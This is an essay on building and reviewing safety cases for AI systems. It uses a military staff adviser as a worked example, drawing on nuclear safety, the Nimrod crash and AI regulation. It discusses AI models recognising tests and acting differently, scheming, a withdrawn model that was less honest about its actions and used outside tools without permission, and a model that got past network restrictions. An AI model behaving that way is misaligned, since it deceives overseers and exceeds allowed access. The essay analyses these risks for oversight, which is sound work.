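| 1. Officers use the adviser only in its operating context, and it cannot issue orders | Network plans; tests of the software that blocks other requests; access logs | A few games in which players try to misuse it |
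| 2. The ministry has identified the important ways in which a recommendation can be harmful | Hazard study; failures from exploratory games; the adversary team's debrief | Finding hazards |
| 3. The model makes a harmful recommendation in no more than 1 in 2,000 consultations | 6,500 clean games; archive replays; checks on the scorers | Supporting a bound, together with a linking assumption |
| 4. Reviewers miss no more than one in ten harmful recommendations | Officers reviewing mistakes that the model really made, at the pace of a crisis | Testing a safeguard |
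| 5. The ministry will notice if any of these claims stops being true, and will act | Incident log; fixed model version; rules for retesting; authority to switch the adviser off | Games for each retest |

The support for claim 2 will always be incomplete, because nobody can list the hazards that nobody has thought of. The ministry can only show that it searched widely, with people who had good reason to find problems.

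Claim 4 needs few trials. If reviewers catch 29 harmful recommendations in a row, the ministry can be 95 per cent confident that they miss no more than one in ten. If it decides beforehand to allow one miss, it needs 46 trials. Finding harmful recommendations for the trials is harder, because the repaired adviser made none in its clean games. The ministry would have to use mistakes from the version before the repair, but the repair may have removed the obvious ones and left others that are harder to catch.

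The argument holds only if all five claims are true. If an assessor is 95 per cent confident in each, and her doubts are independent, her confidence in all five together is 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 77 per cent. To reach 95 per cent overall, she would need to be 99 per cent confident in each. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. They suspect that high confidence is very hard to reach even for the lowest claims in the tree, especially where someone has to judge uncertain future outcomes. That difficulty would apply to claim 5, which is entirely about the future.

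The safety case should include a written reply to the possible defeater that the adviser played 6,500 clean games because it recognised them as exercises. The usual check compares failure rates in labelled and unlabelled games, but an adviser that never fails has the same rate in both. Testers can instead compare how forceful its first-ranked option is in each. They can also discard every game in which its reasoning mentions a test. If that removes one game in ten, they need about 720 more games to get back to 6,500, because some of the replacements will also be discarded. This reply does not cover an adviser that recognises tests without mentioning it, so the case should list that as a remaining risk.

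The sceptic could also say that reviewers share the model's blind spots. The ministry can reply that it measured how often reviewers miss the model's own mistakes, and that one reviewer sees the original reports before the adviser's summary. But the miss rate may be high enough for the defeater to succeed. If it is 26 per cent, the model's limit tightens to 1 in 5,200, and by the rule of three the ministry needs about 15,600 clean games. The ministry would then have to run more games, improve the review or withdraw the claim.

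### "We wargamed it and found nothing"

Suppose the developer offers a much shorter case, whose only evidence for the same top claim is a report of 300 clean games. Those results are consistent with a failure rate of 1 in 100. Even if each game counted as one consultation, the model could make 20 harmful recommendations a year at that rate, while the minister will accept only one in ten years that gets past the reviewers.

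Running more games would fix only the number. Even 60,000 clean games would not show why the games resemble real work, how the scorers would have recognised a failure, or what stops officers from using the adviser for something else.

The same report can still support claim 2. If capable adversaries ran the 300 games across many kinds of crisis, it is evidence that the ministry searched thoroughly for hazards. A developer can't use it to prove the top claim, because a search for hazards doesn't estimate how likely they are.

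### Safety where tests cannot reach

The United States has set limits on the probability of accidental nuclear detonation that no realistic number of tests could confirm. On 14 March 1968, Carl Walske, chair of the committee linking the Pentagon with the Atomic Energy Commission, sent the commission two limits for new weapons. In storage and normal handling, the chance of an accidental detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In a crash, fire or similar event, it must not exceed one in a million per accident. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) traces these limits, known as the Walske criteria, to a series of accidents. In the most recent, less than two months before the letter, a B-52 carrying four nuclear weapons crashed and burned near Thule in Greenland.

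The weapons have been in 32 real accidents without a nuclear detonation, but that is too few to support the limit. Even if all 32 had been independent trials of one design, the chance of a detonation could still be as high as 9 per cent per accident, about 90,000 times the limit. To support the limit by testing alone, engineers would have to put about three million weapons through accidents.

Engineers therefore divide the task between separate subsystems. If two subsystems fail independently, each in no more than 1 in 1,000 accidents, both will fail in no more than one in a million. About 3,000 tests without a failure can support the 1-in-1,000 claim for each subsystem. Wolfgang explains that a one-in-a-million failure rate for a single subsystem would be almost impossible to verify, because the tests would use up far more parts than the weapons will ever need.

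Meeting the limit then depends on the two subsystems failing independently. If a common cause, such as a fire that reaches both subsystems, disabled them together in 1 in 10,000 accidents, the risk would be a hundred times the weapon's limit. Testing each subsystem on its own would not reveal this shared weakness. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for the safety of the whole weapon, try to secure independence through design principles they call isolation, incompatibility and inoperability.

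Isolation keeps energy that could set off the weapon away from the parts needed for a detonation. Barriers surround those parts, and switches stay locked until they receive the right signal.

Incompatibility means choosing a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. When a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, two bombs fell from it. A bomb that falls by accident goes through much the same conditions as one dropped on purpose, so designers responded with a unique signal that indicates human intent. They also avoid signals that match the output of a common power supply.

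Inoperability means that a vital part fails permanently before the barriers do. Wolfgang compares it to a fire sprinkler, whose small tube must melt long before the steel head around it. The design relies on a known physical property, so engineers don't have to predict how the fire will start. They learned why this matters in 1964, when a bomber slid off an icy taxiway in Indiana and caught fire. Its five weapons went from extreme cold to intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated.

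Testing also plays a part in this, though a smaller one. Donnell (2011) states in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that it is "impossible to test-in safety", because destructive tests cost too much, suitable facilities are lacking, and no number of tests could cover every possible accident. But tests showed that the old designs were unsound. Engineers had assumed that soldered joints would come apart in an accident and that a short circuit would leave the weapon a dud. When they tested cables, circuit boards and switches under accident conditions, the parts behaved unpredictably and could let electricity through to the weapon's charging circuits. Today engineers run destructive tests on samples from the stockpile to check that parts still behave as designed.

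According to a slide from Sandia National Laboratories, a very severe environment is not necessarily the most hazardous, which matters when designing stress tests. For example, a fierce fire might destroy a vital part at once, while a smaller one might damage a barrier and leave the weapon able to work.

Donnell and Wolfgang both wrote as Sandia employees, and their papers explain the method but do not prove that any particular weapon meets Walske's limits. The method's main strength is that an outsider can check the reasoning about a melting point without having to trust anyone's estimate of how often aircraft crash.

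The surest protection was to remove the danger, but this had practical drawbacks. Early bombs had a removable capsule of nuclear material, and without it an accident could set off the conventional explosive but not a nuclear detonation. Designers gave up this design because capsules were hard to track, exposed workers to radiation and could not be inserted into a missile in flight. The day after the crash at Thule, the United States also stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air.

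### Design limits for the staff adviser

The ministry can apply the same principles. For isolation, it can keep the adviser on a network with no connection to the system that transmits orders. For incompatibility, it can require every order to carry a code that the adviser never receives, so that nobody can mistake generated text for an order. For inoperability, it can use ordinary software to switch off the ranking whenever a listed source stops working, and keep it off until an officer has checked what happened.

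Removing functions from the model also helps. If ordinary software always adds "wait" to the list, the model can no longer cause harm by omitting it. If the ministry doesn't want advice on opening fire, it can block requests for it.

These measures can provide most of the support for claim 1, and they can make claim 3 easier to support. The adviser that fails in 30 per cent of ultimatums needed about 15,000 clean ordinary consultations, because failures in ultimatums used up 3 of the 5 allowed per 10,000 consultations. If software hands nine in ten ultimatums back to the staff, ultimatums account for only 0.3 of those 5 failures, and about 6,400 clean ordinary consultations are enough. The ministry must show that the software catches nine in ten, and 29 successes in a row would be enough to show this. However, officers lose the adviser's help when they face an ultimatum.

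Nuclear safety is a poor model for the rest of the case. Engineers know the temperature at which a metal melts, but nobody knows a comparable point beyond which a language model reliably stops giving persuasive bad advice. A barrier can stop the adviser from sending an order but not an officer from believing what he reads, because the ministry bought the adviser to influence his decisions.

### When a second line of evidence helps

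A ministry may hope to combine several imperfect lines of evidence into a strong one. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, calculated when this works for an imaginary safety system. The claim is that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. One "leg" of the argument is a run of 4,602 tests without a failure, and the other is a proof that the program meets its specification. The tests can mislead if the "oracle", the person or program that judges the outputs, can't recognise a wrong one, and the proof can mislead if the specification is wrong.

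In the table, doubt is an assessor's probability that the claim is false after both tests and proof have succeeded. The examples also differ in other assumptions, so they illustrate what can happen but do not isolate the effect of shared errors.

| Errors in the oracle and the specification | Doubt after the proof alone | After the tests alone | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coincide less often than chance would produce | 12% | 12% | 4.5% |
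| Coincide more often than chance would produce | 12% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| Almost always coincide | 3.4% | 0.04% | 3.3% |

In the most favourable row, the second leg removes nearly two-thirds of the doubt. Simply multiplying 12 per cent by 12 per cent would give 1.4 per cent, a third of the correct figure. A cleaner comparison holds the chance that the specification is wrong at 20 per cent and changes only the overlap, meaning whether the oracle would be wrong in the same cases. The remaining doubt is 0.022 per cent if the oracle would still be right in those cases, and 9.8 per cent, about 450 times as much, if it would always be wrong.

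In the last row, adding a successful proof to successful tests makes the assessor far less confident. Littlewood and Wright assume that a proof against a wrong specification always succeeds, so a successful proof makes her more suspicious of the specification. Since a wrong specification almost always comes with a faulty oracle, she then distrusts the tests too. Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts hold beliefs like these, and take no position on whether the effect occurs in practice.

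Even a clean run on its own can reduce confidence. In another of their examples, 17,921 tests without a failure lower an assessor's confidence from 99.6 to 66.8 per cent, because she begins to suspect that the oracle is missing failures. That example also uses unusual starting beliefs, but the suspicion is reasonable. A ministry that expected a few mistakes in 6,500 games and saw none should check its scorers before relying on the result.

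If several lines of evidence come from the same simulator, one flaw in it can undermine them all. Suppose the ministry runs ordinary games, red-team campaigns and a retest after the repair in one simulator. There is a 10 per cent chance that the simulator's reports are too unlike real ones for any result to carry over, and each line of evidence has a further 10 per cent chance of being invalidated by a flaw of its own. The chance that any one line is worthless is 19 per cent. The chance that all three are worthless is about 10 per cent, nearly all of it due to the simulator, and further tests in that simulator can't bring it below 10 per cent. If each line used a separate simulator with independent flaws, the chance would be 0.7 per cent.

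Replays of archived requests would help because they use real reports, but they depend on the same scorers, and the adviser might recognise them as tests too. Before counting lines of evidence, the ministry should list the assumptions behind each and look for any that they all share. Barrett and colleagues also suggest that diverse arguments for the same claim might make high confidence easier to reach, and Littlewood and Wright's results show that this depends heavily on what those arguments have in common.

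### Tests that come after the design

Feakins and colleagues think AI safety researchers start their arguments too late. They say most published AI safety cases treat a finished model as safe because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine, they point out, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and bird-strike tests are only one step. They want a safety case to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the system.

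They sketch such an argument in GSN. Its top goal is that an AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The two hazards they consider are a model that hides its real aims and one that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each hazard, they ask what the developer did during development, at deployment and afterwards. For weapons, a developer might filter the training data, train the model to refuse, add safeguards, and name the person who accepts any remaining risk.

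They also question citing the use of safety cases in other industries as a reason to adopt them for AI. Joshua Clymer and colleagues do this in an influential 2024 paper on AI safety cases, as do Buhl and colleagues. If AI developers leave out the work that engineers in those industries do during design, that history gives them little reason to expect the same protection.

Clymer, Buhl and their colleagues have a partial answer. Buhl and colleagues use deployment as their main example, but say that a safety case can also inform a decision to start training and that a development team can use one throughout a system's life. Clymer and colleagues deliberately focus on deployment, but note that developers could adapt the framework to decisions about further training.

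They could also reply that engine makers can often calculate what a design change will do, while AI developers usually have to train a model and test it to find out. The example Feakins and colleagues give of reducing risk during development supports this reply. They cite a training method that cut scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. Researchers obtained those figures by testing trained models.

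The criticism therefore gives a stronger reason to include design decisions in a safety case than to leave out testing. The decision to keep the staff adviser off the order network belongs in the case, and no amount of later testing could replace it. But claim 3 is about how a particular language model behaves, which nobody can yet establish from the design alone.

### Taking a procedure to a new deployment

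*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) proposes a safety case that starts from the rules around AI systems. Chen keeps the models and their task the same, changes one rule and checks whether behaviour becomes more dangerous. In Chen's game, three AI agents hold resources and decide how much to pay into a common fund. If the fund falls short, a rule determines which agents the game eliminates. Chen ran 33,924 games, testing five rules in 228 settings with seven models.

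Changing only the rule changed the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. No rule was safest for every model. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro, which lost 9 per cent of its agents, but the most dangerous for Claude Haiku 4.5, which lost 58 per cent. A developer who chose that rule by testing Gemini would therefore have needed to test the rules again before switching to Haiku.

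The wording of the rule also mattered. When it said that the poorest agent would be eliminated, GPT-5.1's agents let this happen in 81 per cent of one-round games. Removing that sentence while keeping the payoffs identical lowered the figure to 22 per cent. Over three rounds, however, it rose back to 65 per cent because the agents inferred the hidden rule from who was eliminated. A one-round test would have made the new wording look like a lasting fix.

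Chen concludes that the procedure should carry over to a new deployment but the numbers should not. The evidence against reusing the numbers is strong, since the results changed so much between models in the same game. Reusing the procedure is still a proposal, because Chen has tried it only in this simple game, where agents cannot talk to one another. Chen names richer settings as the next step.

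The method's safety-case template states a hazard, five claims, limits on failure, defeaters and duties to monitor the system. It leaves each deployer to set the limits and lists the defeaters without answering them. One defeater is the gap between the trial environment and real use, so a deployer who reruns the procedure must still assume some link between trial results and real use. The template compares estimated failure rates with the limits but doesn't specify how many trials are enough. Chen played four to six games for each combination of model, rule and setting. That is plenty for comparing averages over 228 settings, but six games without a failure in one setting leave open a failure rate of up to 39 per cent. A deployer should compare the limit with the highest failure rate that the trials leave open, as the ministry does for claim 3.

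The ministry could use the method on its own review procedure by giving the same officers similar recommendations and changing only what happens when nobody responds within ten minutes. In some games the recommendation would go ahead, and in others it would wait for approval. Comparing the two would show how far claim 4 depends on that rule. If the ministry later replaces the model, it can reuse every test plan in the case, but it will have to play the 6,500 games again.

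## Reviewing the case and deciding whether to deploy

The staff adviser's safety case now goes to reviewers who did not write it. They must decide whether the argument holds and then advise the minister, who can approve, restrict or refuse the adviser. Certification has failed before in cases where a reviewer with access to ordinary records could have seen the problem.

### The Nimrod's safety case

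On 2 September 2006, the RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister whom the British government asked to investigate, published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He concluded that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a duct carrying very hot air from the engines. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before the crash. Haddon-Cave found the safety case full of errors and thought that a competent one would have prevented the accident.

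BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified, yet gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. Anyone who counted the entries in the hazard log would have noticed that it wasn't. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had not read BAE's reports.

A second check, against the fault records, would have taken little longer. The safety case rated a fuel leak as "improbable", meaning it might happen once or twice in the life of the fleet. The RAF's board of inquiry later went through those records and found about 40 leaks a year. That figure contradicts the rating, though it doesn't give the probability of a fire, because most of the leaks were nowhere near a hot duct.

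Haddon-Cave traced the poor work to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for more than 30 years. In effect, people treated those years as a clean run. But engineers didn't modify the aircraft for in-flight refuelling until the 1980s, so flights before then provided no evidence about the risk that killed XV230's crew.

### A stress test that stayed the same

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy or guarantee a large share of American home loans. A 1992 law required their regulator, OFHEO, to set the capital each company needed by simulating ten years of severe losses and interest rate shocks. Both companies passed this stress test until shortly before the government took control of them in September 2008. The rescue cost the Treasury about $187 billion, though the companies later paid it large dividends.

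In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), Frame, Gerardi and Willen studied the part of OFHEO's model that predicted losses on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. They found that OFHEO never updated the model's equations or parameters while the rule was in force, and that its scenario for falling house prices was too mild. Each fault made the model badly underestimate both the losses and the capital the companies needed.

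A reviewer could have found either fault without foreseeing the crash. She could have compared the model's predicted defaults on recent loans with the actual defaults. She could also have run the model with increasingly steep falls in house prices to see how large a fall would exhaust the capital. European regulators later asked nuclear operators for a similar search, for cliff edges. Acting on the findings would have been harder, because the model was part of a published regulation and OFHEO could change it only by making a new rule.

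Repeated quarterly passes added little because each came from the same model with the same blind spots. The staff adviser's case has a similar weakness because it relies on old files to estimate how often ultimatums arrive.

### Questions for the reviewer

These two failures, and the weaknesses in the adviser's own evidence, suggest a short list of questions.

1. Which hazards are still open, and who accepted them? The reviewer should count them herself.
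2. Which records could contradict the estimates in the case, and has anyone compared them?
3. When did anyone last update the simulator, the scenarios and the list of failures that scorers look for?
4. How much worse would conditions have to be before the conclusion changed? The adviser's case fails if officers miss 26 per cent of harmful recommendations instead of 10.
5. Do the clean results come from the same model version, safeguards and kind of user as the claim?
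6. If the fault had been there, would the tests have found it?
7. What finding would make the reviewers reject the case, and could they do so without losing their jobs or their contract?

She should also reproduce some of the evidence by rereading a random sample of games. If scorers overlooked a harmful recommendation in one game in twenty, a sample of 59 would include at least one such game with 95 per cent probability. An afternoon of rereading can expose careless scoring, but it can't confirm a failure rate of 1 in 2,000, and it will reveal the scorers' mistakes only if she recognises harmful recommendations that they did not.

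### Does a safety case make people reason badly?

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects that safety cases encourage poor reasoning. Someone asked to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that fits that conclusion, whereas someone asked how dangerous it is can answer "very". The Nimrod's safety case supports the objection, since most of those involved began by assuming that the aircraft was safe.

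The reply is that the bias comes from the pressure to deploy, which exists with or without a safety case. Without one, a developer can keep its reasoning in a few people's heads, where nobody can challenge it. In its 2024 sketches of safety cases, Anthropic doubts that anyone can mathematically guarantee an AI system's safety, but thinks that a case should be "clear and checkable" and, ideally, bound the probability of catastrophe. Haddon-Cave wanted to make safety cases shorter and easier to understand rather than abolish them, and suggested renaming them "risk cases".

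This answers only part of the objection, because a checkable argument helps only if someone is willing to check it. The ministry could ask a second team, with the same access to the evidence, to write the case against the adviser. It could also have each reviewer write down an estimate of the failure rate before reading the developer's conclusion. If the estimates are far above the limit, reviewers should not lower them just because the developer's argument is well written.

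Reviewers also need time and the freedom to disagree. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in October 2026 that the company rushed from launch to launch and left too little room for care. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he wants AI laboratories to have layers of backup against human error, as nuclear plants and busy airports do. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

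That month OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly or work with outside experts. They give one side of an employment dispute. But if people who write or review safety cases share that fear, the answer to the seventh question on the list is bad, and outsiders should give less weight to a case that drew no internal objections.

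### One failure can stop a deployment

Under the minister's decision rule, a serious failure can stop deployment by itself, but a clean run can permit deployment only if the other claims in the case also hold. The adviser's 6,500 clean games support claim 3, which is about the model. They can't make up for a gap in claim 1, such as an undocumented connection to the system that transmits orders.

"Serious" must be defined before the tests begin, because a long enough search will find some failure in any language model. A failure is serious if it shows that a claim in the case is false, or if it causes a kind of harm that the minister has ruled out. If the adviser had got a message into the order system in one game, Claim 1 would be false, and that one example, if reproducible, would be enough to stop deployment. A single harmful recommendation in 6,500 games would not show that a claim is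 false, because the limit of 1 in 2,000 allows for a few. But the true rate could then be as high as about 1 in 1,400, so the case would be unproven. The ministry could investigate the failure and test further under rules it had set in advance.

OpenAI applied the first half of the rule in September 2026, when it withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned release. In a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. These findings were reason enough to withhold the model, even without an estimate of how often customers would be harmed.

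Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. The company hoped to train the same underlying model further and use it for later versions. Those versions would need new tests, for the same reason the staff adviser needed them after its repair.

The withdrawal shows that OpenAI's internal tests can stop a release. It is weaker evidence of how reliably they do so, since outsiders don't know which of OpenAI's released models would have failed a stricter review.

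### What OpenAI requires of itself

OpenAI had a deployment rule before it adopted safety cases. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The rule requires a judgement about risk, but "sufficiently" does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

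OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, the day the withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra became public. In it, the company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. Ideally, that documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls such cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

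The guidelines that follow contain much that a reviewer would want. A research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must approve a run. Staff record their dissents by imagining beforehand how the run might go wrong, and they list the remaining risks. The Indian Express adds that developers should track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further training, and keep unalterable records of agents' actions. It also points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment.

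Mowshowitz welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He is wary of lists of remaining risks because they omit risks that nobody foresaw. The evidence for the staff adviser's claim 2 also omits unforeseen risks.

By 18 November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to customers. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so outsiders can't tell which ones it will review.

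OpenAI has also let in outside assessors. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that on 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
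- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The last claim matters most to a reviewer, because detecting no attempts means little if monitors would have missed them. Apollo will publish its conclusions and limitations. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz thinks this access falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

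### Tests, audits and arguments in law

A test shows how a model behaved under certain conditions. An audit checks whether a company followed a rule or its own policy, so it can be no more demanding than that rule or policy. An argued case has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Legislators have been more willing to require tests and audits than argued cases.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, which sets out how they will manage catastrophic risks. Developers can be fined up to $1 million for violating their framework, but a vague framework is hard to violate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from older high-risk industries. The median score was 18 per cent and the highest was 34 per cent. Every company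 scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. The scores cover written commitments, and a company's practice may be better or worse. But an auditor who has only the written framework will often be unable to say whether the company kept to it.

The audit requirement in Illinois law adds a check on compliance but does not make a developer argue that its risks are acceptable. In September 2026, OpenAI backed two California bills that would build up the AI auditing profession, one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors.

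The European Union's code of practice comes closer to requiring an argued case. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, they provide a framework and also explain, for each model, why the remaining systemic risk is acceptable and under what conditions that justification would no longer hold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the Californian and the European requirements. It applies to the company's released models and, in some cases, to those it uses internally.

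The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced by two US House members in July 2026, would assess compliance and adequacy separately. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuseonx, reports that large developers would have an annual audit of whether they followed their own frameworks. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed body to judge whether the framework, if followed, keeps catastrophic risk acceptably low. The newsletter warns that a shortage of licensed assessors could delay new companies indefinitely. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

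On 30 November, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed stricter rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases them on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a limit on the speed at which AI can improve itself, and control of the pace of development. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, developers would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and regulators could block training, internal use or release. A much more capable model could not help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. Regulators could also stop models that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei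 proposes no figures for the thresholds.

Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period and postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, wants to go further and ban AI too powerful for people to control. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports required risk reports but fears that companies could satisfy the letter of the law with a document written only for the regulator. He notes that Anthropic already has one framework for SB 53 and another of its own. The Nimrod's safety case, which also existed mainly to satisfy a requirement, shows the danger of this.

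OpenAI published its own proposal within hours of Amodei's. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross a capability threshold. This nearly amounts to requiring a safety case, although OpenAI leaves open who would enforce it. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders can't verify the ones OpenAI has published because they come from its internal code.

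| Rule or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirement | Argued case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law | A published framework that the developer follows | No |
| Illinois's audit law | Law | Audits | An audit is not one |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with a law | A framework, and a justification of each model's remaining risk | Largely |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Annual audits; for the largest developers, an outside judgement that the framework is adequate | In part, for the largest |
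| Amodei's principles | Proposal | Risk assessments, outside tests and audits, power to block | In part |
| OpenAI's thresholds | Proposal | Proof of adequate safeguards at each threshold | Nearly, with enforcement undecided |

The American proposals may not become law for some time. Democrats won large majorities in Congress in November, but Wiblin expects in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a strong AI law would still need enough votes to override a presidential veto. For now, a buyer such as the ministry will get an argued case from an American developer only if it asks for one in the contract.

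### Releasing the adviser in stages

The minister can approve the adviser for limited use instead of refusing it or giving it to every officer. Buhl and colleagues point out that deployment has many degrees, from access through a controlled interface to publishing the model itself. Each degree needs its own claim, and a narrow release needs less evidence because less can go wrong.

The ministry could begin by running the adviser alongside the staff and withholding its recommendations until the officers have decided. Its mistakes would then do no harm, and testers could compare its advice with the staff's on real crises. But this stage wouldn't test whether officers would catch those mistakes, because they never have to review them.

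Next, one trained watch could use the adviser for 200 consultations. This small release would limit the harm to the ministry if the safety case is wrong, but would provide little evidence that it is right. If the adviser's failure rate were ten times its limit, or one in 200 consultations, it would make about one harmful recommendation during the release. With reviewers who miss one in ten harmful recommendations, the staff would have about a 10 per cent chance of acting on one. Two hundred consultations without a failure would still leave open a failure rate of up to 1.5 per cent, or 30 times the limit.

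### After one clean year

Suppose the whole staff then uses the adviser for a year, and the year is clean, with no known harmful recommendation in 2,000 consultations. By the rule of three, the adviser's error rate could still be as high as 0.15 per cent, three times its limit of 0.05 per cent. An adviser exactly at the limit would have a clean year 37 per cent of the time. With evidence from real use alone, the ministry would need three clean years to support the adviser's limit, and 30 to support the limit for the adviser and its reviewers together.

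The year is still useful because it tests the linking assumption. If the games had been badly misleading and the adviser failed once in every 200 real consultations on average, the probability of a year without failures would be about 1 in 23,000.

All of this holds only if somebody would have noticed the errors. If the staff notices half of them, the highest error rate that the evidence cannot rule out doubles to 0.3 per cent. An officer who accepts bad advice has no reason to report it, and a needless escalation may later look like a rival's aggression. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI began publishing regular reports on its models' misbehaviour in September 2026, after acknowledging some incidents only once outsiders had made them public. It warned that the reports describe single instances and do not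 show how often misbehaviour occurs. To calculate a rate, somebody has to count the occasions when nothing went wrong and know how many failures the monitoring misses.

The ministry can measure that by inserting known harmful recommendations into ordinary work and stopping them before anyone acts on them. As in the trials before release, catching 29 in a row would support claim 4. The exercise also gives reviewers practice they would rarely get with a good model. Officers from another department can then reread a random sample of real consultations, working from the original reports, to look for mistakes that the whole staff shares.

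### What reopens the case

The ministry should decide before release how many harmful recommendations in a year will reopen the case. An adviser exactly at its limit will make one a year on average, so reopening at the first one would cause many false alarms, but waiting for more would leave a bad adviser in use for longer.

| Harmful recommendations in a year that reopen the case | Chance of reopening if the adviser is exactly at its limit | If it is at three times its limit |
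|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 95% |
| 2 | 26% | 80% |
| 3 | 8% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 35% |

These figures assume that errors are independent and that the staff notices all of them. If it notices half, a threshold of two catches the worse adviser in only 44 per cent of years. Two is a sensible choice, since an unnecessary review takes some officers a few weeks. Acting on even one harmful recommendation should reopen the case at once, although the limit allows one in ten years, because it may reveal a kind of mistake that the reviewers can't see.

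Some changes should reopen the case before anything goes wrong. A new model version needs new games, and a new type of crisis or a connection to another system takes the adviser outside its operating context. If six ultimatums have arrived by June and the case was based on two a year, the weights behind its failure rate are probably out of date.

A near miss elsewhere can also be a reason to review the case. In November 2004, nearly two years before the loss of XV230, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. That aircraft landed safely, and Haddon-Cave thought the incident should have been a warning. The team working on the Nimrod safety case finished it a few months later without properly reconsidering the danger from the ducts. If another government reports that its copy of the adviser escalated over a drifting mine, the ministry should replay that crisis before its own staff face a similar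 one.

While a safety case is being reviewed again, someone must have the authority and the means to restrict the system or switch it off. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got past its network restrictions in September 2026. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI has since built a "control room" that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Switching off the staff adviser would be just as quick, but officers who have relied on it for a year may have lost the habit of drafting options themselves, so the ministry should have them work without it one day a month.
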